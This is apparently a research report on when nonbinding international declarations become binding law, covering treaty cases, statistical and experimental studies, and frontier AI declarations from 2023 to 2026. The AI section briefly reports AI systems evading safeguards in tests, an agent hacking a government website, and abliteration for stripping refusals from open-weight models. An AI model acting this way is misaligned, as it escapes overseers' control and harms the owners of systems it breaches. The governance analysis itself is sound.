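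The fastest hardening in the table came through trade. Codex standards gained legal weight as soon as they existed, because the WTO agreement already referred to them. Trade links can also make staying out of a treaty expensive, as the Basel Convention does by restricting trade with non-parties, and can supply penalties that a treaty lacks. Victor found that the few flagrant violators of the Montreal Protocol, such as Russia, changed their behaviour only in response to outside incentives, especially large compensation programmes and threats of trade sanctions.

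Five of the seven treaties in force regulate something that crosses a border: waste (in two of them), chemicals, modified organisms or personal data. A government can start applying such a rule to its own imports or exports, which takes less help from other countries than protecting a foreign forest. The best counterexample is the Budapest Convention, which has more than 80 parties and no trade link. Market pressure can also fail to produce a treaty. European boycotts persuaded Malaysia, but not India, to support a forest convention. So market access isn't necessary for hardening, though it often makes a rule faster to apply and harder to avoid.

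### Conditions the cases do not support

Some rules became binding without first working as voluntary ones. Governments tested the chemicals procedure voluntarily and turned it into law once it worked. But France made the debris guidelines binding while most operators worldwide were still not complying with them, and the space treaty had no voluntary trial. The chemicals treaty took about five times as long as the Basel Convention to follow its nonbinding text. A working procedure gives negotiators a tested design, but it may also make a treaty seem less urgent.

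Nearly every text had a host organisation, so having one does not separate the texts that hardened from those that did not. The best evidence that a host helps is that UNEP managed the waste guidelines and the waste treaty as a single project. But governments created the UN Forum on Forests partly to consider a legal framework, and 25 years later there is no forest treaty. Which governments belong to the host may matter more. The Council of Europe, whose members are fewer and more similar than the UN's, concluded a cloning ban that the UN could not, although the ban covers far fewer countries.

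The chemicals procedure is again the one good example of a text that hardened with industry support for uniform rules. Leading industry associations came to back it after years of objections. Timber exporters facing different private standards had a similar reason to want one set of rules, but governments did not agree on a treaty. The waste export ban became law even though most waste traders opposed it. Companies can also support a voluntary code to avoid legislation. In *Commitment and Compliance*, de Jonge Oudraat and Simmons (1999) cite the Sullivan Principles for firms operating in South Africa under apartheid and the McBride Principles for firms in Northern Ireland as codes through which companies could pre-empt government regulation.

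### How the theories' predictions fared

Guzman and Meyer's prediction fits the cases best. In most of the successful cases, the parties could already keep the rule, or could do so cheaply, before it became law. Victor found the same pattern in other environmental treaties. A 1985 protocol required European countries to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent from 1980 levels within eight years, and several had met that target almost as soon as they signed. The United States led the campaign for the 1972 treaty on dumping at sea after passing its own law. Victor argues that governments choose commitments that match what they are doing anyway, an explanation that gives the treaties less credit than Guzman and Meyer's does. The waste export ban, which required exporters to give up a profitable trade, took more than 25 years to enter into force.

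*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that states accept binding law as uncertainty falls. That argument has a mixed record, as the treaties on space and modified organisms showed. Settled facts probably matter most to states that would lose something under a rule.

The cases in the table support Shaffer and Pollack's emphasis on powerful states, since no text became enforceable against a major holder's government over its sustained objection. Shaffer and Pollack also expect problems after powerful states agree, because even in developing countries that look weak in negotiations, domestic groups with different interests can be strong enough to obstruct a rule when the government tries to apply it.

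Raustiala's trade-off explains several features of the chemicals treaty but not the Budapest Convention or the American debris rule, both of which became more demanding as they hardened. The cases give little support to the idea that a cascade of adoptions leads to law. The chemicals procedure spread widely before the treaty, but two governments largely wrote the space treaty, and only 35 states signed the Basel Convention at its final conference.

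### What other comparative studies found

Most published comparisons cover whether states obey nonbinding texts, not whether the texts harden. Shelton (2000), in *Commitment and Compliance*, expected compliance to depend on the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation and how specific it was. The project covered human rights, the environment, arms control, and trade and finance. De Jonge Oudraat and Simmons report that, in a talk on the early findings, Shelton said compliance was better when duties were specific, when the text was linked to binding law and when some state took the lead. Environmental norms at APEC, a forum of Pacific economies, failed because no member took the lead.

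One of the project's findings that does concern hardening is that human rights texts mostly came before treaties, while environmental texts usually came after them and filled in details. The waste and chemicals texts in the table contradict the environmental part of that finding. The difference may come from the choice of cases, since two of the project's four environmental examples were measures adopted under existing treaties, on Antarctica and on migratory species.

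The 1975 Helsinki Final Act never became a treaty, and analysts disagree about how well it worked. Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* calls it one of the most successful human rights instruments, because regular review conferences kept attention on the Soviet bloc. Shelton's project found that monitoring was fairly good but compliance was declining. A nonbinding text that already has review conferences may gain little from becoming a treaty. *Soft Law* (Shelton 2008) concludes that nonbinding texts can lead to law and are sometimes as effective as law, but that breaking them has only political consequences.

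Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff (1998), in *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments*, studied how governments put commitments into practice. Raustiala and Victor concluded that almost all countries comply with almost all of their binding environmental commitments. Victor later attributed this mainly to how little the commitments required. Kirton and Trebilcock's 2004 view of soft law as a substitute for failed treaties fits forests and cloning, but not waste, data protection or computer crime, where officials had a treaty in mind from early on.

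*Soft Law, Hard Law, and Effective Implementation of International Environmental Norms* (Skjærseth, Stokke and Wettestad, 2006) is the comparative study closest to the question of hardening. It examines efforts to protect the North Sea, cut cross-border air pollution and limit fishing subsidies. Ambitious nonbinding texts put pressure on reluctant states in talks over binding rules, but the pressure depended on the issue being politically prominent and on reasonable agreement about the risks and the available responses. This supports the idea that focusing events matter, and it suggests why a scandal achieves little while experts still disagree about the remedy. The study also found that states could set up intrusive reviews under nonbinding texts, so a government that wants verification need not wait for a treaty.

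*Hard and Soft International Law and Their Contribution to Social Change* (Bradlow and Hunter, 2020) concludes a newer collection that uses case studies to examine how lawyers and their clients choose between binding and nonbinding law. Because the collection focuses mainly on this choice, it adds more to the theories of why states start with soft law than to the evidence on what happens afterward.

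### How much one case can change

These 22 texts are well known, often because they led to something, so they are not a random sample. Including the hundreds of forgotten resolutions would probably lower the success rate. The texts are also not all independent of one another. Two share the Cartagena Protocol, two share the failed cloning talks, and the OECD and the Council of Europe wrote their privacy texts side by side. Finally, the table covers only movement toward binding rules, so it omits shifts in the other direction. *Soft law in the Paris Climate Agreement* describes one such shift, a decisive move away from binding obligations in climate governance.

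The conditions also tend to occur together. The chemicals procedure had a working trial, narrow duties, a mandate with a deadline, two host organisations, industry support and a direct connection to trade, and the main exporters accepted it. It met almost every condition, so it can't show which ones mattered. Victor had the same difficulty explaining why liberal states comply with environmental treaties, because those states also tend to be rich and open and to have independent courts, and the effects of these traits are hard to separate.

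Coding decisions matter a great deal with so few cases. If "agreement" means that most of the main holders accepted the central rule, six of the twelve treaty efforts had it: space, waste, chemicals, computer crime, data and ocean fertilisation. Five of those six produced law in force, compared with two of the six without agreement (the waste export ban and the protocol on modified organisms). The gap is large, but by Fisher's exact test, chance alone would produce one at least as large in the same direction about one time in eight.

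In August 2019 the export ban was still one ratification short. An analyst making the same comparison then would have counted one success without agreement instead of two, and calculated the probability as one in 25. Croatia's ratification a few weeks later made the case for agreement look much weaker, although nothing had changed in the other eleven efforts.

Coding the Budapest Convention differently has a similar effect. Russia and China have many skilled hackers and reject the treaty, so one could reasonably say that the main holders disagreed. With that change to today's coding, four of the five efforts with agreement succeeded, as did three of the seven without it. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in four.

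## What statistics and experiments show about binding form

Twelve treaty efforts are too few to settle which conditions matter. In studies with much larger samples, researchers have counted thousands of treaties, pooled findings on treaties' effects, and emailed companies around the world to test whether mentioning international law changed their replies. But few of these studies compare a binding text with a nonbinding one on the same subject, so most provide only indirect evidence about hardening.

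### Fewer new treaties

The UN Secretary-General keeps the official copies of more than 500 multilateral treaties. In *When Structures Become Shackles*, Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) found that states added between 34 and 37 per decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, but 20 in the 2000s. National and UN records show a similar fall.

| What Pauwelyn and colleagues counted | 1990s | 2000s | Change |
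|---|---|---|---|
| New multilateral treaties held by the Secretary-General | 37 | 20 | −46% |
| The same, with amendments and protocols | 109 | 77 | −29% |
| Multilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 406 | 262 | −35% |
| Bilateral treaties in the UN Treaty Series | 12,566 | 9,484 | −25% |
| Treaties sent to the US Senate | 210 | 136 | −35% |
| French multilateral treaties, excluding European ones | 206 | 90 | −56% |
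| Dutch treaties of all kinds | 1,427 | 1,197 | −16% |

Pauwelyn and colleagues also report that the Secretary-General received no new multilateral treaty in 2011, 2012 or 2013. The figure for 2013 is out of date, because states adopted the Arms Trade Treaty that April and the Minamata Convention on mercury that October. Treaty-making has slowed, but it has continued since then with the Paris Agreement and the UN Cybercrime Convention.

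Of the seven successful treaty efforts in the case histories, only the Rotterdam Convention belongs in the first row of the table. The Basel Convention dates from 1989, just before the table's period. Other bodies or governments hold the treaties on space, computer crime and personal data, and the remaining two successes are additions to existing treaties. All seven still fit the trend, because governments had adopted them by the end of 2001. The ocean fertilisation amendment of 2013 is still not in force. The hardening since then, in the rules on orbital debris, came through French and American licences.

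One possible reason for the decline is that most subjects that need a treaty already have one. Such saturation can't fully explain it, because governments have dealt with newer subjects such as the internet mainly through informal norms and networks from the start. Pauwelyn and colleagues also point to a change in what governments want, but accept that it is hard to prove which cause matters most.

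### The American turn to nonbinding agreements

*The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) studies the same shift within the US government. The researchers built two databases with more than 3,000 nonbinding agreements between American officials and their foreign counterparts. One covers joint statements, which are usually public. The other covers formal nonbinding agreements. Many of these are not public, so the researchers sent freedom of information requests to more than twenty federal agencies and sued three departments.

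The number of binding agreements fell over the same period. President Clinton's administration sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year and President Obama's about five. President Biden's had sent three in total by the end of 2022. Executive agreements, which bind the United States without a two-thirds vote in the Senate, averaged 257 a year under Clinton and 148 under Obama. A State Department series lists 62 for 2022.

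A president can make a nonbinding agreement on almost any topic without asking Congress, and until September 2023 the government did not have to report or publish it. When Congress asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he replied that getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible". His answer weakens Guzman and Meyer's claim that ratification is usually easy, at least for the United States. But executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, have also declined, so that requirement explains only part of the shift to nonbinding agreements. Bradley and colleagues also consulted officials and experts in more than a dozen other countries and found a similar shift in many of them.

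The increase in nonbinding agreements is harder to measure than the fall in binding ones. No central register of nonbinding agreements existed, and older documents are easier to lose, which could make the increase look steeper than it was.

### Why there is no conversion rate

No published dataset appears to link declarations to the treaties or laws that later incorporated their content. The treaty counts start from binding texts, and the American databases start from nonbinding ones without tracking what happened to each one, so nobody can say what share of declarations become binding.

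The 22 texts in the case histories can't show how often nonbinding declarations harden, because they are not a random sample. Fourteen of them, or 64 percent, hardened at least partially. If researchers found 200 forgotten declarations on similar subjects and none had hardened, the share would drop to 6 percent.

Recent texts are also hard to classify, because four of the seven successful treaty efforts took about 12 years or more to go from the nonbinding text to law in force. Counting a declaration from 2021 as a failure would be premature, but leaving out all recent texts would ignore the years when treaties became rarer. Researchers would also have to decide which nonbinding texts to include, since nobody expects some of them, such as a memorandum between two agencies on sharing weather data, to become treaties.

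A usable study would draw declarations at random from a complete list, follow each for at least 20 years and check any later law for borrowed wording. The American databases could provide part of that list.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

Whether binding form changes behaviour is a separate question from how often states choose it. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises their 2022 synthesis with colleagues. According to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that only 82 of them reported their results in enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

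The studies measured different outcomes, from child labour to trade. To combine the results, the team converted each one into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A large Z-statistic means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the treaty's effect may still be small, because a small effect in a very large sample can also produce a large Z-statistic.

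Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security showed no measurable effect on average. Outside trade and finance, the team compared four features that negotiators can put in a treaty:

- procedures for complaints
- oversight of the parties
- transparency requirements
- enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body.

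Only enforcement was associated with better results. The team had planned the comparison by enforcement before seeing the data, in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*. Trade and finance treaties, however, worked with or without enforcement.

Treaties from smaller negotiations and from economic bodies such as the OECD and the WTO also seemed to do better. The result for economic bodies is hard to interpret because they mostly negotiate the kind of treaty that worked best anyway.

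The effects were larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves, with their publicity and contact between officials, may influence governments more than the legal duty does. The chemicals treaty fits this explanation, since governments applied most of its rules years before they had to. But a government may change its laws so that it can sign, in which case the prospect of a legal duty caused the change. A study that starts at entry into force would miss that change.

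The synthesis compares having a treaty with having none, not with having a declaration of the same content, so a finding that environmental treaties had no average effect does not mean that nonbinding texts would do as well. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* gives one reason to doubt that they would. The code is a nonbinding request that rich countries limit how they recruit doctors and nurses from poor ones. Eleven months after its adoption, and again after four years, researchers questioned people who knew the policies of four high-income countries. Both times, most said that the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation.

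Poirier and Hoffman go further than their evidence when they conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement. States choose whether to accept enforcement, and those that do may already intend to comply.

### How states' choices bias the results

This problem, which statisticians call selection, arises whenever the states that join a treaty differ from those that stay out in ways that also affect their behaviour.

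Suppose 100 countries use a toxic chemical, and 50 of them already plan to phase it out. A new treaty bans the chemical but has no effect on anyone's plans. Forty-five of the countries with plans join, and so do five of the others, which then ignore the ban. The treaty looks very effective even though it changed nothing, because 90 percent of members phase out the chemical, compared with 10 percent of non-members.

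Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child deaths and vaccination, points out that some governments ratify human rights treaties without intending to keep them, to gain admission to an organisation or avoid criticism. In the 2022 synthesis, the children's convention had the worst results of any treaty, including increases in child labour. It is more likely that some governments with worsening records had a reason to join than that promising to protect children caused more of them to work.

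States' choice between binding and nonbinding form creates the same bias. If Guzman and Meyer are right, states make rules binding when most of them can easily comply, so compliance with binding rules will be high even if their legal force has no effect. If states instead choose treaties mainly where the temptation to cheat is strong, as Abbott and Snidal expect, binding rules will look less effective than they are.

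Researchers have several ways to reduce the bias. The study of the children's convention used a synthetic control, which combines data from countries outside a treaty into a comparison country whose earlier record matches that of a member. The method works poorly when almost every country has joined, and every UN member except the United States has now ratified the convention. An earlier study by the political scientist Beth Simmons used factors that influence ratification but should not otherwise affect children's health. It found that ratification had a weak benefit for measles vaccination and none for vaccination against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

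Another common method, difference-in-differences, compares how much members and non-members changed over the same years, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. *The relative effectiveness of overlapping international institutions* applies the method to air pollution in Europe. The UN's 1988 Sofia Protocol limits nitrogen oxides but has no penalties, while a European Union directive was backed by the EU's enforcement powers. The protocol's apparent effect in reducing emissions came from countries that were also subject to the directive.

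Both agreements are legally binding, so the result supports enforcement rather than binding form. Selection may also explain some of the result, because the study finds that governments' enthusiasm for pollution rules partly explains which agreement worked better.

### The North Sea declarations

The North Sea allows a rare comparison of declarations and binding rules that addressed the same pollution and involved much the same governments. According to OSPAR's *North Sea Conferences*, the first ministerial conference was held in 1984 partly because some countries were dissatisfied with slow progress in the existing organisations. These included commissions that two binding treaties on marine pollution had set up in the 1970s.

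At the second North Sea Conference, in London in November 1987, ministers from eight countries and the European Commission adopted a declaration with precise figures and dates (*Second International Conference on the Protection of the North Sea*, 1987).

| Source of pollution | Nonbinding target of 1987 |
|---|---|
| Persistent toxic substances from rivers | Cut by about 50% between 1985 and 1995 |
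| Phosphorus and nitrogen in areas at risk | Cut by about 50% between 1985 and 1995 |
| Dumping of industrial waste | End by 31 December 1989, except for harmless materials |
| Burning of waste at sea | Cut by at least 65% by 1 January 1991 and end by 31 December 1994 |

Ministers also agreed that they might have to limit the most dangerous substances before there was scientific proof that they caused harm. In The Hague in 1990, they raised the target to 70 percent for mercury, cadmium, lead and dioxins.

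Binding rules followed in 1991, when the European Community adopted directives on sewage treatment and on nitrates from farms. In 1992 governments signed the OSPAR Convention, which replaced the two older treaties. It entered into force in 1998, after the ten-year period in the London declaration had ended. In 1995 the North Sea Conference's *Ministerial Declaration of the Fourth International Conference* reported substantial progress in turning the earlier declarations into compulsory international and EU law. The ministers were assessing their own work, but the directives and the convention support their claim.

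Skjærseth and colleagues found that flexibility contributed more to the declarations' greater ambition than ministers' ability to skip ratification or their lack of concern about the cost of promises they did not have to keep. The conferences could be limited to the countries around the North Sea, while the older treaties also had members such as Spain and Portugal, and ministers could choose which industries to concentrate on. Skjærseth (2006), in *Protecting the North-East Atlantic*, adds that the conferences sped up decisions in both the treaty commissions and the EU.

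The binding rules changed conduct more than the nonbinding ones did. Skjærseth and colleagues attribute this partly to preparation, because governments negotiate a legal duty more thoroughly and so know better how they will meet it. The advantage disappears if they weaken the targets during negotiations. Without binding rules, the results were uneven. Most of the countries met the 1995 target for phosphorus, which they could largely remove at sewage works, but missed the target for nitrogen, much of which came from farms.

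This comparison is better evidence than one between unrelated treaties, because it involves the same sea and most of the same governments. It still can't separate the effect of legal force from the effect of time, because the binding rules came later, when governments knew more about the pollution and had already started to reduce it.

### Firms that sell anonymous companies

Randomised experiments avoid selection bias because the researcher decides who receives which message. The largest such experiment on international rules concerned shell companies, which have no real business but can own assets and hold bank accounts. Criminals use them to hide money. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, says authorities must be able to trace every company to its real owner. Firms that set up companies should therefore ask customers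 for proof of identity, such as a passport copy.

For *Causes of Noncompliance with International Law* (2015), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants and emailed 1,793 such firms in 177 countries and 1,722 in the United States, asking how much a company would cost and which documents they would need. They randomly varied what the emails mentioned, such as international or domestic law, extra payment, or signs of risk. They counted a firm as compliant if it asked for proper identification and noncompliant if it offered a company without it.

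*Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) found that mentioning international law in emails to firms had no significant effect on whether they complied. Offering to pay a premium made firms less likely to comply. American firms were less willing to sell an anonymous company when the email mentioned the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. Firms were apparently more worried about a domestic agency that could punish them than about an international standard.

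Allred, Findley and colleagues found an exception in a related experiment, reported in *Anonymous shell companies*. They wrote to 1,639 firms in 176 countries, randomly varying whether the message mentioned international law, penalties, proper conduct or none of these. Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich OECD countries, and the tax-haven firms did respond to mentions of international law. Rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to tighten their rules, so these firms had reason to take an international standard seriously.

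These experiments involve the FATF's standards, which are formally recommendations but which governments put into national law under threat of being blacklisted. The experiments therefore do not compare a treaty with a declaration. They are also a weak test of legal duty, because the researchers varied a reminder of rules the firms may already have known, and the reminder came from a customer who wanted to avoid the rule.

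*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) gives preliminary results from a second round of enquiries to firms. The first round, in 2010 and 2011, involved 7,146 enquiries to 3,773 firms. In 2020 and 2021, the researchers sent 5,400 enquiries to a pool of more than 6,000 firms. They compared the replies with a database of financial secrecy laws in 61 countries and territories from 1990 to 2015. By 2015, even the worst of these jurisdictions had stricter laws on paper than most of the best had in 1990.

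Firms' behaviour did not improve between the two rounds and may have worsened. The comparison is imperfect because the pool of firms changed and the legal database ends five years before the second round. In tax havens, however, stricter laws were associated with better conduct in the first round.

### Experiments on policy elites

In experiments published in 2014, Emilie Hafner-Burton, Brad LeVeck, David Victor and James Fowler asked 92 American policy elites and 509 university students whether they would ratify hypothetical trade agreements. Participants were more willing to ratify agreements that had an enforcement mechanism. Their skill at strategic reasoning, measured with games, had about twice as large an effect on their willingness.

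This result concerns a different situation from Victor's own account of the ozone treaty, with which it seems to conflict. In that account, countries that feared strong enforcement would accept only weak enforcement. Penalties in a trade agreement protect a country's exporters against cheating by others, and survey participants lose nothing if the penalties later fall on their own side. Ozone negotiators, however, knew which of their governments might fail to comply. Like the synthesis, the experiment tested the effect of enforcement, not the effect of making an agreement binding.

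### Agreement and conflict with the case histories

The statistics and the cases agree most clearly that rules changed conduct when a body such as the EU or a national agency could punish violations. Trade rules also worked better than others. The evidence also suggests that small groups reach agreement more easily, since two superpowers wrote most of the space treaty and the Council of Europe agreed on a cloning ban when the UN could not.

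The evidence on monitoring is mixed. The synthesis found no benefit from oversight or transparency, whereas observers credit review conferences with much of the Helsinki Final Act's influence on the Soviet bloc. Neither finding is strong enough to outweigh the other. The synthesis averages over very different treaties, and a review that embarrasses one government may have no effect on another. The judgement about Helsinki rests on a single case with no comparison.

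The shell company results also show a weakness in counting a rule as hardened once national law includes it and an agency can impose penalties. Many countries' rules on company ownership would pass that test, yet firms still offered to break them. The FCC could fine DISH because a satellite's orbital position is easy to check. By contrast, regulators seldom see the emails in which a firm agrees to sell an anonymous company, and the researchers saw them only by posing as customers.

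## Frontier AI declarations: what they say, who signed and whether promises were kept

Governments and AI companies adopted at least nine nonbinding texts on frontier AI between November 2023 and December 2026. Governments began by recognising that advanced AI could be dangerous. By late 2026 some companies were promising to disclose what their models can do, support outside testing and build ways to shut models down. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China. The only texts that both countries signed, the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, ask little of developers.

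| Text | Who adopted it | Notable absentees | Most precise promise | Deadline or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Russia | Support a research network on frontier AI safety | Further summits |
| Seoul Declaration (May 2024) | 10 countries and the EU | China | Cooperation between national AI safety institutes | A network of institutes, from November 2024 |
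| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (May 2024) | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the company's own limits | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 |
| Paris summit statement (February 2025) | About 60 governments and organisations | United States, Britain | An observatory on AI's energy use | No safety deadline |
| New Delhi Declaration (February 2026) | 88 countries and organisations | No leading AI power | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills and trustworthy AI | A summit in Switzerland in 2027 |
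| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | United States, China, Britain, France, Japan, India | None by the signatories; they ask others to act | None |
| Paris Declaration on AI safety and security (November 2026) | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list | United States, China, Google, Meta | Developers disclose known risks and build shutdown mechanisms | None |
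| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Developed with AI companies, academics and others | Not a text for states to sign | Human control and accountability | None |

In the ninth text, an accord that technology executives signed after a White House meeting in September 2026, companies promise to police themselves.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In the Bletchley Declaration, governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the declaration also describes AI's "enormous global opportunities", and finds the same pairing of risk and opportunity across international texts on AI. This pairing makes a declaration easy to sign, because each government can emphasise the half it prefers.

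The Bletchley Declaration is mildly worded. In it, governments "encourage" developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency" about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, and "resolve" to support research, but they set no dates for either. The summit produced one lasting product, an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has appeared in several editions.

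In Seoul six months later, a smaller group of governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, and to prepare proposals before the next summit. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign.

The companies went much further than the governments. Under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, each company promised to:

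- assess severe risks before deploying a model, and during training where appropriate
- set thresholds above which those risks would be intolerable
- explain how it would keep risks below the thresholds
- publish all this in a safety framework before the summit in France.

If a company could not reduce the risks enough, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is still the most demanding promise in any of the texts. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, taking advice from outsiders such as its home government "as appropriate". It may also revise its approach as the science develops, if it publishes its reasons.

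### From safety to opportunity and back

French President Emmanuel Macron wanted the February 2025 summit in Paris to shift the emphasis from risk to innovation and investment. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that Paris drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people representing 30 countries. The larger guest list made consensus harder to reach.

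Participants report in the official text, which the Prime Minister of Canada also published, that they "identified priorities and launched concrete actions". Most of those actions had little to do with dangerous models. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* describes an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency, and a coalition of companies for sustainable AI. The signatories took note of the Seoul company commitments without adding to them and did not adopt the shared thresholds that ministers had promised to work on.

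Published counts of the signatories vary slightly. The Brussels Times counted 58 countries, and Pinsent Masons, a law firm, counted 60 states and territories. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not. Britain declined partly because it found the text too weak. A spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

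The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 attracted the widest support of any frontier AI declaration, including from the United States, China and Britain. It focused on skills, economic development and access to AI, and left safety largely to voluntary measures by industry. Leading developers separately promised to publish anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises could help governments plan for changes in employment, but they do not limit what a developer may build.

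None of the AI summit texts is binding, so governments had no legal force to give up in exchange for more demanding content. The main trade-off seems to have been between demanding content and wide membership. The governments at New Delhi could include almost everyone because they asked very little of signatories.

### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland returned to the subject of dangerous models in an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal refers to AI systems that had recently evaded safeguards during tests and "gain[ed] unauthorized access to real-world systems", and it makes three requests.

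1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
3. UN members should build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

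Despite the word "mandatory", the request creates no legal duty, because the leaders address it to companies, which cannot impose legal duties on one another. The leaders also did not promise to pass testing laws themselves.

The third request is also weaker than much of its publicity suggested. The leaders proposed to "explore creating" an institution, which is a step before negotiating one. The institution would set standards and convene governments, with no stated power to punish anyone. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) correctly describes the new body as a possibility, under a headline about a call for international oversight. Reports that the leaders had demanded binding oversight went beyond the text. The call is not a negotiating mandate either, because no international body adopted it. It does put verification and capability thresholds on governments'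 agenda, which the 2025 Paris statement did not.

The launch announcement, President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), counted 22 leaders from 20 countries. There were more leaders than countries because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, as did the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later. Another country may have joined, since the list was open to new names, or one of the counts may be wrong.

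The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which all have AI companies or large data centres. But the signatories do not govern the companies with the most capable models, so they could apply most of what they ask for only to products sold in their own markets.

About a week later, executives from leading technology companies met at the White House and signed an accord that Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes as "morally binding". A moral obligation has no legal force, so the accord is nonbinding. The week before the meeting, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents hacked into an Australian government website during testing. Like the earlier accidents in space and biotechnology, the AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to nonbinding texts.

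### What developers promised in November 2026

On 9 November 2026, Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video. The resulting *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) contains the most detailed promises since Seoul. It combines firm verbs with important qualifications.

| Promise | Limits on the promise |
|---|---|
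| Developers "commit to disclose" capabilities, limitations and known risks | No deadline, and no rule on how much detail to give |
| Developers support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements |
| Developers build mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use | Only for operations "within their control", and no rule on when to use the mechanisms |
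| Signatories comply strictly with safety standards | Only standards that national authorities have set or recognised |
| Signatories publish evaluation results in a standard format | Only "non-sensitive" findings |
| Policy makers offer confidential channels for whistleblowers | Only for concerns about "systemic risks" raised "on reasonable grounds" |

The wording has changed a lot since Bletchley, where governments only encouraged transparency. Covering internal use is also important, because a company can use a powerful model for its own work for months before the public sees it.

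But the promises have not become steadily stronger. In Seoul, companies said they would stop if they could not make a model safe enough. In November they promised to have a working off switch, but did not commit to using it. The signatories cite the Seoul commitments as groundwork without repeating the promise to stop.

The commitment to obey national standards could be substantial in a country with strict ones, but a company can keep it without changing anything where there are no standards for frontier models. Its effect therefore depends on regulators, some of whom have already written parts of the earlier company promises into law.

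The wording on incidents is weaker again. Signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information about serious events, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". For models with published weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), developers "acknowledge" the danger of abliteration, a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, but do not promise to prevent it.

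The declaration names no body to receive reports from companies and sets no date for a review. It recognises the work of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed group of AI safety institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit. The network can compare testing methods, but the signatories gave it no authority to decide whether a company has kept its promises.

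### Who signed in November

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands, together with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch list, published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits the civil society organisations and one company, Sakana AI of Japan.

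The three extra countries probably joined after Canada published its list, because the Canadian page describes the statement as open to new endorsements and still being updated. Neither government explained the difference over Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) also reported six countries and ten companies, including Sakana AI, on the evening of 10 November. Six countries therefore appear to have signed at first, and the Dutch government soon listed nine.

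The wording also differs slightly. In the Dutch text and in the version from Macron's office, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), participants agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits "verification", which might be an editing error or a trace of an earlier draft. The omission has little practical effect, because even the longer version contains no verification procedure.

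More importantly, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Macron wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from everyone", but not everyone had signed.

The signatories have also changed from one text to the next, so the texts do not amount to one growing agreement. Only five of the 20 companies in the Seoul commitments appear on the November lists: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Five of the 20 countries behind the September call signed in November, and Germany, Singapore and Australia were not among them. A company's absence does not necessarily mean it rejected the content, since some may not have been invited.

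### The Dumfries House Principles

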